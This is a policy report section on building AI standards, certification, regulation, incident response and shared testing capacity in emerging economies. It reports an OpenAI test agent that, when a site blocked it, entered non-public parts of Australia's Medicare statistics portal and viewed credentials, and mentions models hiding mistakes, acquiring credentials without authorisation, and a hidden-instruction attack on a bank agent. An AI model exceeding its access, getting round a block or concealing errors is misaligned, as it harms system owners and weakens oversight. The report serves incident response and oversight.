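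### Who writes the standards

SC 42 is more open to emerging economies than the network of safety institutes. In September 2025 it had 49 participating members, which can vote, and 26 observing members, which can only follow the work and comment. An archived ISO page lists 31 and 16 for December 2020, so total membership grew by 60% in less than five years. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 puts the share of developing countries at more than a third, or about 25 of the 75 members. According to Diab's *AI Overview*, a set of slides by the committee's American chair, each participating country has one vote, so Rwanda formally has the same voting power as the United States.

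Influence depends largely on who drafts the text and runs the meetings. In a list of 17 officer posts from ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), people from rich countries held 15, and China and South Africa held one each. More than 800 experts contribute to the committee's work, and about 250 attend its main meetings, half of them online. Attending online saves a small standards body the air fare, but it still has to pay an engineer to read the drafts.

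A country can gain a lot from one well-chosen specialist. In October 2024, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) supported an Indian, Srinivas Poosarla, as editor of a proposed guide to removing personal identities from training data. The resolution passed, although the United States objected and Brazil abstained. The parent committee, which oversees IT standards in general, met in São Paulo in May 2026. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) lists 25 participating members, seven of them emerging economies: Brazil, China, India, Nigeria, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. The same few large countries can afford to take part repeatedly, and smaller ones would probably do better to share experts or choose one or two standards that matter to them.

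Dias warns that highly technical standards can exclude local knowledge. In a joint statement in Seoul in 2025, the IEC, ISO and the International Telecommunication Union promised to give more weight to social context, but someone from the places concerned still has to supply that context.

### Why there are so few certifiers

A country that helps write a standard still needs people who can apply it. Dias reports that certification bodies in many developing countries lack the money and staff to add AI to their work. The standards are new and few people understand them well. An auditor needs to know enough about machine learning to challenge an engineer, and people with that knowledge can earn more in industry or abroad.

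Galdon Clavell and Magaard find that the bodies that accredit certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001, the certifiers themselves and the organisations certified so far are almost all in rich countries. They describe uptake as minimal in sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America and most of South and Southeast Asia, and India's accreditation body had only recently begun to adapt its system to the standard. Without a local accreditation body that covers AI, a certifier in Nairobi has to seek approval from a foreign one, at foreign prices, or sell certificates that few buyers abroad will trust.

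Stricter qualifications could make the problem worse. Dias fears that strict professional standards would put assessors in developing countries out of business, since many came to the work by unusual routes and cannot easily get internationally recognised credentials. But lowering the standards would defeat the purpose of accreditation. It would be fairer to test what assessors can do, for example by giving them a system with known faults and seeing which ones they find, and to subsidise the examination fee.

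Galdon Clavell and Magaard think the real shortage is of paying customers, because expertise will grow once somebody has to buy it. The 13 light assessments that Eticas did with Germany's development agency in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region offer some support for this view. Developers readily shared code and data, and many of the fixes were cheap. But a team that carried out every recommendation gained no certificate, no advantage in public contracts and no easier access to funding. Without such benefits, few companies will keep paying for assessments.

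### Laws that create customers

Dias names regulation as one of the main sources of demand for AI assurance. Most developing countries have no AI law that requires assurance, and one interviewee told Dias that the companies buying it there are mainly those with international clients, because of rules such as the EU's. American securities law in the 1930s offers a precedent. Galdon Clavell and Magaard credit it with creating the modern financial audit industry almost from nothing.

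A country does not always need a general AI law to develop an AI assurance industry. Britain had no such law in 2024, when a government study counted 524 firms selling AI assurance, with more than 12,500 employees. These firms could sell to large banks, insurers and exporters that had their own reasons to pay. A country with fewer such customers will probably depend more on legal requirements to create demand.

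Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023, would create such requirements. Regulators could accredit assessors under it, so a Brazilian assessor could get a credential at home that Brazilian companies had to respect. The Senate passed the bill in December 2024, but it is not yet law. In June 2026 the president of the Chamber of Deputies, Hugo Motta, said that the report on it was still being drafted and that a vote depended on agreement with the Senate (Correio do Povo, *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento*). The following month Congress put off the vote until after the October elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). By 1 October the bill had 37 other proposals attached to it (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026), and on 5 November it was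 still in the Chamber (Caldero, *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*, 2026).

Existing authorities have acted despite this legal vacuum. Startupi notes that companies had to adapt at once to strict requirements from Brazil's electoral court for the 2026 elections. A committee of the Chamber has also approved a narrower consumer bill, described in TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). The bill would give people a right to human review of automated decisions and require audits for algorithmic discrimination, but it too has yet to become law.

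Vietnam has moved faster. Its National Assembly passed the Law on Artificial Intelligence in December 2025, and the law took effect on 1 March 2026. It requires high-risk systems to undergo a conformity assessment before anybody uses them. A recognised certification body must assess some of these systems, while providers may assess the others themselves. The share that needs an outside certifier will largely determine how much work the law creates for local firms. If the government requires outside certification for too many systems before there are enough certifiers, useful products will be delayed. Governments must also consider whether strict rules for foreign companies would provoke trade retaliation.

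A legal duty can fail if it is badly designed. New York City requires employers that use hiring algorithms to commission a yearly bias audit. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that fewer than 5% of the employers covered published one. They add that the required tests compare overall averages, so a system can pass while treating one group unfairly at one stage of hiring. They would instead require results for each group, checks throughout a system's life and publication of the findings.

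### One regulator that did not wait for an AI law

India's central bank could issue its draft guidance on model risk without a new act of parliament, while Brazil's AI bill has been in Congress since 2023. Under the draft, a bank must either train staff to do independent validation and fairness assessments or buy these services from another organization. If hundreds of lenders bought the same kind of test, an Indian laboratory would have a reason to develop a good one.

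The central bank also has working practices that a new institute would need years to develop. Its inspectors already visit banks, read confidential files and follow up on faults. A certificate could help them decide where to look first. If they found that a bank's loan software was refusing honest applicants, they could make the bank change the cut-off or bring back human review.

A sector regulator covers only its own field. A central bank can set rules for how banks use an American model, but it would have no say if a state welfare department used the same model to decide who receives a pension. Some products, such as chatbots that people use for companionship, may have no obvious regulator. A government that chooses this route should list its high-stakes uses of AI and assign each one to an authority. Otherwise, gaps will remain between regulators even as the strong ones improve.

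### Whether regulators can test general-purpose models

Critics reply that officials who understand credit or medicine may know very little about large language models. Galdon Clavell and Magaard accept that auditing requires technical skills most oversight bodies still lack, even in rich countries. A general-purpose model also falls within the remits of several regulators. The same model may read bank statements, summarise police reports and answer patients' questions, so three authorities could each pay to find the same defect, or each assume that another was looking for it.

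Supporters answer that a sector regulator seldom needs to test the model. Galdon Clavell and Magaard urge evaluators to measure impacts instead, and they consider it largely a myth that AI is an impenetrable black box. Eticas has audited systems without the owners' cooperation by using data on outcomes, evidence from the public and experiments. In the loan example, the central bank could order banks to report approvals and refusals by language and district. A statistician with no training in machine learning would notice that banks refused people with Marathi documents more often.

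The answer works best for frequent decisions whose results somebody records. Often nobody records them. Galdon Clavell and Magaard observe that developers have no incentive to collect data on impacts, and that the organisations using the systems often lack the means. In lending, a bank also never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so the regulator would have to add experiments, such as the paired applications described earlier. Outcome data also arrive after people have been hurt. That may be tolerable for a wrongly refused loan that the bank can reconsider, but not for a model that could help somebody attack a payment system. For such dangers, regulators would need access to a specialist team, either in a domestic institute or abroad.

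Regulators could buy much of the remaining expertise from accredited laboratories. They would still need a few staff who can specify a test, notice when a laboratory has chosen an easy one and explain the result to a judge. Two or three such people in a central bank would cost far less than a laboratory. They would also have the authority to order a change, which the Eticas auditors lacked when nobody published their child-welfare report.

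## The case for incident response first

Testing and certification mostly happen before a system has hurt anyone. People who favor starting with incident response think a country with little money should first prepare to respond when harm occurs. States can't test every AI system their banks, hospitals and ministries will use, but they can all learn to notice, report and contain failures. Most already have a computer emergency response team (CERT) with a reporting address and contacts abroad, so they would be extending a working team.

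*The AI alarm is loud. The incident response is too quiet*, an October 2026 article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, makes the case for putting incident response first. It argues that a slowdown in AI development is very unlikely because the American and Chinese governments have both rejected one. The practical question is therefore how quickly a country can detect an AI incident, establish what happened and tell the people who need to respond.

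The article's main example is an intrusion into an Australian government website. An AI agent that OpenAI was testing internally was looking for figures on public spending on skin medicines. When the site blocked it, the agent got into non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, where it ran commands and viewed internal files and credentials. Officials have found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

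*When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agent got in on 18 June and that the company discovered this on 11 August, 54 days later. OpenAI took about another 30 days to notify the government, and it did so by emailing an agency's general inbox, where nobody opened the message for five days. A legal deadline and a staffed inbox are both inexpensive and could have removed most of those last 35 days. The first 54 days are a harder problem because OpenAI had not noticed what its agent was doing.

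### How a CERT works

Brazil's national team, CERT.br, publishes a description of its work, and its routine is typical. Its constituency, meaning the networks it serves, is every network that uses Brazilian internet addresses or a .br domain name. Reports arrive by email, and the team works office hours from Monday to Friday. Staff triage the reports by checking that each incident is real, judging how serious it is and deciding which to deal with first. Then they work out who can fix the problem, such as an internet provider, a university or a team in another country, and put those people in touch with one another.

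CERT.br describes its most valuable service as being "an information hub". It does not repair other organisations' systems, which it cannot access, and it has no authority to order anybody to take a website down. It also warns that it has too few staff to answer every report.

The team also records each incident for its public statistics and looks for new kinds of attack that call for general advice. It sometimes warns of problems that nobody has reported. Since 2003 it has run honeypots, decoy computers that record attempts to attack them, and partners abroad send it data about vulnerable machines in Brazil. CERT.br writes to the owners with instructions for testing and recovery. Companies are more willing to share details because the team treats reports as confidential by default and removes names where it can.

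India's team, CERT-In, does similar work, backed by law. Its *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022) require companies and government bodies to report listed incidents within six hours of noticing or hearing about them, keep 180 days of computer logs in India, and supply information when CERT-In demands it. Those that refuse may be punished.

Brazil's voluntary system works best when the victim needs help, as a company under attack usually does. A bank whose own AI agent has misbehaved can switch it off and gains little by telling anyone. India's approach is likely to bring in more reports of such failures.

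### From one team to a worldwide network

A centre at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States first used the name "computer emergency response team" in 1988, according to Encyclopedia.pub's *Computer Emergency Response Team*. Cristine Hoepers, who manages Brazil's response team, CERT.br, recounts its history in an article published with Medina Macaya's *Building trust in the digital environment* (2026). Brazil opened its internet to commercial use in 1995, and security incidents multiplied. A group of network specialists debated the problem for a year and proposed a small coordinating body that would leave most of the work to others. The body started operating on 1 June 1997.

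The new team had few staff, so it concentrated on passing reports to the right people, keeping statistics and persuading large organisations to name a contact or set up their own teams. The organisation that manages .br domain names pays for all of the team's work. Since 2004 CERT.br has taught courses developed at Carnegie Mellon, so it did not have to design its own, and more than 2,000 specialists have completed them. Hoepers attributes much of the trust in the team to its origins among people who already worked together.

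India's team, CERT-In, opened inside the government in January 2004, according to Digital India's *Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (ICERT)*, and the government formally appointed it the national agency in 2009. It runs a round-the-clock help desk and now also oversees separate teams for sectors such as finance and power. In 2025 it ran 122 drills with about 1,570 organisations, according to PIB's *CERT-In* (2026), a government fact sheet.

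Both teams belong to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a global association. FIRST had only 53 members when CERT.br began, almost all of them in Europe and North America. CERT.br joined in 2002 and, according to TF-CSIRT, a European association of such teams, CERT-In joined in 2006. Membership gives a new team foreign colleagues to contact in an emergency and shared definitions of what a response team does. FIRST also maintains colour labels that show how widely a recipient may share sensitive information. Members from emerging economies can shape these rules. CERT.br's staff helped write several of FIRST's frameworks, and one staff member sat on its board in 2012 and 2013.

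Donors increasingly influence where such teams expand. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (Albayaydh and Flechais, 2026) reports that scores from a standard assessment of national cybersecurity now help direct hundreds of millions of dollars in aid. The assessment's users have included the World Bank, the International Telecommunication Union and the Organization of American States. A government that wants aid for handling AI incidents would therefore benefit if the assessment covered them.

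### A data leak without an intruder

Suppose the Indian bank from the loan example introduces an AI agent that answers shopkeepers' questions and emails them copies of their documents. At 10 a.m. on a Monday, a shopkeeper asks for her latest bank statement, and the agent emails her the statement of another customer with the same name. She calls the bank to complain.

The clerk who takes the call treats it as an ordinary complaint, and the bank's security team does not hear about it until three in the afternoon. The six hours arguably began with the phone call, so the bank has one hour left. It switches off the agent's access to customer files, preserves the logs and sends CERT-In a short report before it knows the cause.

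According to *Cybersecurity 2026* (Narayanan, Gupta and Sakarya, 2026), CERT-In gives the report a tracking number, analyses the incident and advises on containment and recovery. The bank also notifies India's Data Protection Board, which handles breaches of personal data. CERT-In's team for the financial sector asks whether the leak has stopped, how many people it has affected and whether other banks use the same model.

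By Wednesday the bank has learned that the agent sent 61 documents to the wrong people over nine days, starting on the day the American company updated the model. The new version searches by name when a customer does not type an account number. The old version asked for the number, which hid the bank's mistake of giving the agent permission to open any customer's file.

The bank and CERT-In both write to the American company. It replies that the model is working as designed and that permissions are the customer's responsibility. The bank therefore fixes the problem itself by restricting the agent to the files of the person who has logged in. Its testers then make 500 requests as customers who share a name with someone else, and every document goes to the right person.

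CERT-In can now write an advisory for all banks that describes the fault without naming the bank and explains how to search old logs for documents sent to the wrong customer. The advisory also recommends restricting what agents can open and repeating the test after every model update. A month later, CERT-In asks the bank whether the fault has returned and requests a final analysis.

### Where the routine fails

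This invented case goes fairly well, partly because a customer complained. The bank's security software looks for intruders, and the agent was using its own password to open files it had permission to open. If the shopkeeper had deleted the email, the leak might have continued for months.

A CERT can also miss the significance of a report because its procedures assume an attacker. After the Medicare intrusion, the Australian prime minister's department reviewed how officials had responded. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that procedures were well designed for malicious activity but not for an incident of this kind. Officials were unsure how novel the incident was, so they did not consider its wider consequences early on. The incident involved unauthorised access, which security staff are used to. An agent misusing its legitimate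 access would be even harder to recognise.

The next difficulty is that a flaw in an AI model may have no patch. When researchers find a flaw in ordinary software, the maker normally issues a patch and the CERT tells people to apply it. A model's maker might need months to change the model's behaviour, or might not accept that anything is wrong. For flaws without a patch, CERT-In's *Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (2026) recommends isolating the system, restricting its access or disabling the faulty feature. This advice still helps when the flaw is in a model. An AI advisory should concentrate on such steps, which the bank can take without the model's maker.

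The maker is often abroad, too. CERT-In's *Guidelines regarding AI-Accelerated Vulnerability Protection and Response Requirements for Original Equipment Manufacturers* (2026) call on Indian and foreign technology suppliers to tell CERT-In and affected customers about serious vulnerabilities immediately. But most of the document is worded as advice, and "serious" means a score of at least 7 out of 10 on a standard scale for software vulnerabilities. A fault that makes a model confuse two customers may never receive a score. An Indian bank could write a stronger promise into its contract if the supplier wants its business enough to agree.

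Some harmful failures also fall outside the legal duty to report. The AI entry in India's 2022 list covers only attacks and "malicious/suspicious activities" affecting AI systems. Other entries cover some accidents, as the table shows for a bank's AI agent.

| What happens | Would India's 2022 list require a report? |
|---|---|
| The agent emails a customer somebody else's statement | Yes, as a data leak |
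| A fraudster hides an instruction in a document to raise the income the agent reads | Yes, as an attack on an AI system |
| The agent pays the wrong person | Probably, as an incident affecting a digital payment system |
| The agent enters another organisation's server while looking for data | Yes, as unauthorised access, once somebody notices |
| After an update, the agent turns away honest applicants in two districts | No entry clearly fits |
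| The agent gives customers false information about their legal rights | No entry clearly fits |

Even when companies must report an incident, the official statistics can fail to show that AI was involved. If CERT-In records the misdirected bank statements only as a data leak, an official who later tries to count AI agent failures will miss the incident.

### What governments have done about AI incidents

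CERTs in emerging economies have so far treated AI mainly as a tool for attackers. On 26 April 2026, CERT-In issued a high-severity advisory on cyber risks from frontier models. Mondaq's *Frontier AI Risk Defence* describes the advisory as increasingly a baseline for judging whether organisations are prepared. The blueprint followed in May and the guidelines for suppliers in June.

The blueprint also covers the AI that organisations run themselves. CERT-In recommends that they list their AI systems, log what those systems do, test them for bias and unsafe outputs, keep people in charge of critical actions and have a way to shut agents down in an emergency. For reporting, however, it refers organisations to the existing six-hour rule, which does not clearly require them to report a biased loan system.

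CeRAI's *AI Incident Reporting Framework for India*, a proposal from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, addresses this gap. It argues that India has no standard way to classify AI risks, which makes reporting inefficient and unclear and leaves people unable to respond publicly to harm. In Brazil, CERT.br's description of its work, updated in January 2026, does not mention AI, although a company could report an AI agent's break-in as an ordinary security incident.

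Emerging economies are not far behind richer ones in this respect. In September 2026, the head of Australia's cyber intelligence agency, Abigail Bradshaw, said that the country had an early warning system for cyber threats but not yet a formal one for AI, according to Xinhua's *Australia missing early warning system for AI threats* (2026). The review of the Medicare case recommended that the government consider compulsory AI safety reports with deadlines. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations in November, but that did not create a reporting duty. Australia does offer a model for the last step of the routine. In *Risks of AI misalignment to Australian organisations*, its cyber security centre, ASD's ACSC, warns organisations about AI systems that pursue aims nobody intended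 and advises them on reducing the risk.

India could move faster because CERT-In created its six-hour reporting duty without a new act of parliament. It might be able to add harmful failures of AI agents just as quickly if they involve security. Biased refusals are harder to fit into a law about cyber security, so those reports would be better sent to the Reserve Bank of India. Either way, the duty needs a threshold, such as the number of people harmed, because staff cannot investigate every wrong answer from a chatbot.

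### More work for the same teams

Response teams are already struggling with their workload. India's CERT-In handled around 850,000 incidents between 2004 and October 2019, according to a parliamentary answer from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology. In 2025 alone it handled more than 2.94 million, over twice the 1.39 million that ThePrint's *Cyber fraud on the rise* (2026) reports for 2022. Part of that increase may reflect the reporting duty that took effect in mid-2022, and an "incident" can be anything from an automated scan to an attack that disables a hospital.

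CERT-In's budget grew more slowly, with its revised allocation rising by 54% between the financial years 2022–23 and 2025–26, to 2.77 billion rupees, according to figures in a March 2026 report by the Indian parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology. The government told the committee that CERT-In was "in urgent need of additional manpower". The government had approved 214 new posts but was still recruiting for them.

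AI adds to this load. In its blueprint, CERT-In warns that attackers can use AI to automate the search for software flaws and to develop ways to exploit them, and that AI may let even untrained people launch sophisticated attacks at scale. More flaws and attackers mean more warnings to write, and CERT-In already published 390 vulnerability notes in 2025.

Incident response also has to be faster. The blueprint gives organisations 12 hours, where feasible, to deal with a flaw that attackers are already using against their most important or internet-facing systems, and one day for other critical flaws exposed to the internet. Rich countries face the same pressure. Australia's cyber intelligence agency issued more than 4,400 warnings in a year, 80% more than before, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026).

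These numbers weaken the claim that a country can cheaply add AI incidents to its CERT's duties. The CERT already has a reporting address and foreign contacts, but it has no spare staff, and urgent patches will usually take priority over a complaint about a chatbot. A government that chooses this route should assign two or three people solely to AI incidents. AI tools can do some of the sorting, although companies restrict access to the most capable models for cyber defence.

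### Whether response comes too late

Critics object that a warning issued after an attack cannot restore a power grid or save people who have already died. Response teams also learn from seeing similar failures repeatedly, but a country might not survive a second disaster of the worst kind. The kind of regulator that Padmanabhuni, the Indian testing specialist, wants could at least delay a dangerous release. Without such powers, he told Business Standard, an industry body functions "more as a coordination forum than a governance mechanism", which is close to how CERT.br describes itself.

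Supporters reply that emerging economies have little power to prevent such disasters by testing. India cannot stop an American company from training a dangerous model, but it can make sure its power companies know how to isolate a control system and whom to call. Drills and shutdown procedures are part of incident response, and they must be in place before an incident.

Supporters also expect smaller failures to give some warning of larger ones. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected behaviour, including models hiding mistakes and acquiring credentials without authorisation. The Medicare intrusion seems to have done little damage, but Australia learned from it that its procedures did not suit AI incidents.

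The reply is convincing for leaks, fraud and unfair refusals, which usually start small and recur, so a quick warning from one bank protects customers of the next. It is much weaker for a catastrophe that comes without warning. Even when there are warning signs, they may appear first inside a foreign company, as they did in the Medicare case, and a government will learn of them only if the company reports them. One emerging economy may struggle to enforce a duty to report, but a company would find it harder to ignore the same demand from twenty countries.

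## The case for sharing capacity between countries

Many governments will never be able to run a testing laboratory, attend every standards committee and staff a desk for AI incidents on their own. Supporters of sharing think these governments should instead pool money and specialists in bodies that serve several countries, and each keep only the work that has to be done nationally.

The case for sharing capacity is partly about cost, because a good test is expensive to build but cheap to reuse, and partly about influence. In November 2026, Barbados and the United Nations hosted a summit on AI safety (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). The prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, said there that small states often get no chance to comment on the rules that affect them. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, noted that 111 of the countries at a UN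 dialogue on AI governance in July had never taken part in any discussion of AI before.

Some of these countries have no realistic alternative to sharing. Urvashi Aneja, founder of the research organisation Digital Futures Lab, expects that many countries in the Global South will not have their own safety institutes in the near future, according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026).

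### One laboratory or ten

An American road safety agency crash-tests new cars and publishes ratings that any buyer can use for free. CSIS suggests it as a model for AI safety institutes. Sharing test results in this way saves money. If banks in ten countries rent the same American language model, one test of whether hidden instructions can mislead the model is useful in all ten. Sharing also helps companies. CSIS warns that proving a product safe by ten different measures in ten jurisdictions is inefficient and often far too expensive.

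Suppose ten countries each want a small laboratory. In this invented example, each laboratory's core costs $3 million a year, which pays for engineers, testing software, computing time and a negotiator to deal with AI companies. Local work costs another $500,000 in each country. A shared laboratory's core costs $4 million, and translation, travel and meetings cost another $1 million.

| Yearly cost, in millions of dollars | Ten national laboratories | One shared laboratory |
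|---|---|---|
| Core staff, software, computing and negotiations | 30 | 4 |
| Coordination between countries | 0 | 1 |
| Local work in all ten countries | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 35 | 10 |
| Each country's share | 3.5 | 1 |

A government with $1 million a year could join the shared laboratory but could pay for less than a third of a national one. Sharing saves a smaller proportion as the cost of local work rises. If local work cost $2 million in each country, sharing would cut the total by 50%, from $50 million to $25 million, rather than by 71%.

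A lot of work has to be done locally, including writing test questions in the country's own languages, trying out the finished systems that its banks and clinics use, explaining the results to regulators and getting companies to fix the faults. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation has pointed out that in some languages, the phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking translates literally as "thrown away water", so an AI system might not recognise an emergency. A shared laboratory could build the software that runs such a test, but only someone who speaks the language would know to include the phrase.

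### An institute for a whole continent

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (August 2025) sets out a plan for a shared African institute. The paper relies on a survey that found evidence of work on AI safety, accuracy and reliability between late 2021 and late 2023 in only 11 of 41 African countries. Only Kenya had all three kinds of evidence that the survey counted: government policies, government actions and work by organisations outside government. The data are now three years old, and a new survey would probably find more.

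The institute would test African models, study the continent's own risks, and set up local teams to deal with particular problems, such as AI-generated political manipulation. It would also help national regulators and argue for African priorities abroad. To evaluate frontier models, it would seek access to powerful computers, which may be the hardest part, since Africa hosts less than 1% of the world's supercomputers. The institute is meant to become a trusted and well-funded centre whose expertise lets African countries detect and reduce harm from AI without waiting for outsiders.

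The same plan includes benchmarks in at least 25 African languages. That would be a large advance, but Africa has more than 2,000 documented languages, as Chenai Chair, from the Masakhane African Language Hub, pointed out at the event that Digital Watch covered. The plan also includes an annual African Union forum on AI safety, with an initial mandate of at least ten years. The forum would draft model regulations and bargain collectively with technology companies for fair terms and better security.

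The institute is still a proposal. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* proposes funding it through companies and non-profits, but sets no budget and does not settle who would run it. The forum has a better start, because the African Union's 2024 strategy already called for an annual conference on AI safety and security.

### The international network

The international network of AI safety institutes is already at work. Gina Raimondo, then the American commerce secretary, launched it at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Germany and Italy signed its founding statement and looked likely to join. But in September the American government announced that Kenya would take the last place among the initial members instead, according to CSIS.

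The United States chaired the network's first meeting in November 2024. ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024) lists three initial priorities: the risks of AI-generated content, tests of foundation models (general models that companies adapt to many uses) and risk assessments of advanced systems. In December 2025 members met in San Diego and dropped "safety" from the name, making it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

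Members of the network appear to work with their own staff and money instead of a common budget. In 2026 they completed a first guide for independent evaluators, which covers how to choose benchmarks and make results comparable. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the guide in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The French institute also published advice for evaluators with few resources. It recommends first identifying the decision a test will inform, then running light tests to see whether deeper ones are worthwhile. A new laboratory in an emerging economy can use both documents without joining the network.

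After the network's 2026 meeting in Seoul, AISI listed the same ten members as in 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Neither India nor Brazil had joined. Galdon Clavell and Magaard count eleven members, one more than AISI lists.

How many of the network's ten members count as developing countries depends on the definition. Kenya is the only one that the IMF classifies as an emerging economy, and its technology envoy, Philip Thigo, calls it the only member from the Global South. But Singapore belongs to the Group of 77, the UN's coalition of developing countries, so a count based on diplomatic alliances could include both. Participation can also be mistaken for membership. AISI announced that the network planned to meet at India's AI summit in February 2026, but India was not a member.

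Kenya's seat also shows that a country can join without a laboratory. When the African proposal appeared, no African country had a dedicated AI safety institute, and Kenya's envoy, Thigo, represented the country in person. His participation gives Kenya a voice in discussions of method but not the capacity to run the tests.

### Networks of researchers

Researchers can share work without waiting for their governments. The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, also known as the Global South AI Safety Research Network, started at India's AI summit on 20 February 2026. Its founders are Digital Futures Lab, the Global Center on AI Governance, ITS Rio in Brazil, the International Innovation Corps and a centre for responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. Indian and Brazilian research organisations thus belong to it, though neither country belongs to the governments' network.

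The network planned five projects for its first year: benchmarks in several languages, a classification of gender-related harms, guidance for governments that buy AI, better evaluation methods, and tests of AI in health care. The guidance for governments may matter most, because researchers cannot force a company to let them test its system, but a health ministry can refuse to buy the system until they have tested it.

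The Indian government's AI mission supports the network, and Microsoft and other industry partners have promised infrastructure and data, according to Digital Watch. This help is valuable to groups with little computing power of their own, but it also means that Microsoft, which sells AI, is helping researchers who may have to criticise its products.

### Pooled money and competing offers

Any of these bodies would benefit from a common fund. Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building, but it was still a proposal on 23 November 2026, and he leaves office at the end of December. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the Barbados summit urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, but the summit did not create the fund.

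Donors already have enough money to start. Even by Galdon Clavell and Magaard's lowest estimate, three per cent of donors' annual spending on AI in international development would pay for the whole shared laboratory in the invented example, including the local work.

Meanwhile, several powers are offering help of their own:

- **The UN.** The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, runs an AI for Good Lab with ten pilot countries. India is one, alongside others from Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Gulf. An October workshop in New Delhi discussed a "sandbox" for checking that AI systems are fair, robust and safe before wide use, according to IANS's *India partners as pilot country with ITU to bridge AI gap* (2026).
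- **The United States.** On 15 November, ten countries signed a declaration under Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on the supply chains behind AI. India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates were among them. IANS's *India, Australia sign AI security declaration amid growing competition over advanced tech* (2026) lists five proposed areas for working groups, including the adoption of AI and AI security.
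- **China.** Its technology companies offer mainly infrastructure. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* cites Huawei's plan to invest $430 million in African data centres, and warns that the dominance of Chinese cloud services makes risks harder for African regulators to manage. American companies are also expanding there.

Little of this help is for testing AI systems. The UN sandbox comes closest, and the American declaration is mostly about minerals, chips and manufacturing. A government that accepted all three offers could still be unable to check a hospital's diagnostic software.

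Every offer also takes up officials' time. At the February launch, Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras noted that other AI safety networks were starting in Africa, in China and through the UN, and asked them to coordinate instead of competing. A ministry with three AI specialists cannot attend every meeting, so it would do better to choose one or two partners that will leave it with tests its own staff can run.

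### A call for mandatory testing

Countries can also pool their political weight. On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Norway and Finland launched an appeal, published in full in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It calls for mandatory testing before companies release frontier models, and for qualified outsiders to have enough access to judge the risks. It asks governments to share reports of serious incidents and ensure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation. It also asks UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards and help verify that countries and companies follow them. The appeal does not bind the countries that signed it.

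The number of signatories varies between reports because leaders kept joining. The launch list has 20 countries and the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later, and Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) reported 26 by 25 September.

Seven of the first 20 signatories were emerging economies: Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc names India among the large AI powers that had not signed by 22 September, along with the United States, China, Britain, France and Japan. Brazil was not on the launch list either.

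So far, emerging economies are not acting as a bloc. Only two of the African Union's 55 members signed the appeal at its launch, and India chose the American supply-chain declaration instead. The two countries whose companies make most frontier models have not signed either. But the signatories still have customers those companies want. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, has proposed letting companies into a market only if they accept the principles of a separate declaration, the Paris Call for AI Security. A company could leave one small market over such a condition, but it would lose much more by leaving twenty.

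### Who pays and who decides

Critics suspect that shared bodies will serve whoever pays for them. CSIS recommended the international network partly to extend American leadership and defend American interests, because its work would mostly affect American companies. NIST's account of the American role includes the aims to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". A government is entitled to pursue its interests, but Kenya cannot expect the network to make incitement in Swahili its first concern.

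Supporters of sharing reply that a country working alone is even more dependent, because it has to use foreign results without any say in how others produce them. Thigo said that "the global north of artificial intelligence is two countries and a few companies". On that view, many richer states also have a reason to cooperate.

The reply is persuasive only if the members control the budget. They could do this by paying most of the costs themselves, limiting any one donor's share and voting on what to test. In the invented example, if half the members stopped paying, the remaining five would each owe $1.5 million a year, still less than half the cost of a national laboratory.

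### Slow decisions and lost skills

Delay is a more serious problem. The international network took about two years after its launch to complete its first guide, while Britain's institute completed its first progress report in less than three months. The comparison is a little unfair because only the guide needed the agreement of ten members, but the need for agreement is what slows shared bodies down. In Barbados, Guterres asked governments to develop a common framework for managing AI risks within a year. That would be fast for the UN, but companies will release many new models in the meantime.

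Supporters answer that not all shared work needs every government's consent. Abhishek Singh of India's AI mission said the Global South network went from first discussions to launch in a few months. A shared laboratory could vote only on its budget and yearly priorities and let its director order urgent tests.

But no shared body can replace national powers in an emergency. According to allAfrica, when Mottley was asked in Barbados whether governments should have a "kill switch" to cut off a company's models, she said yes and wanted it to be a condition of buying the models. Ten governments could negotiate that contract term together, but each would need its own officials to decide when to use it.

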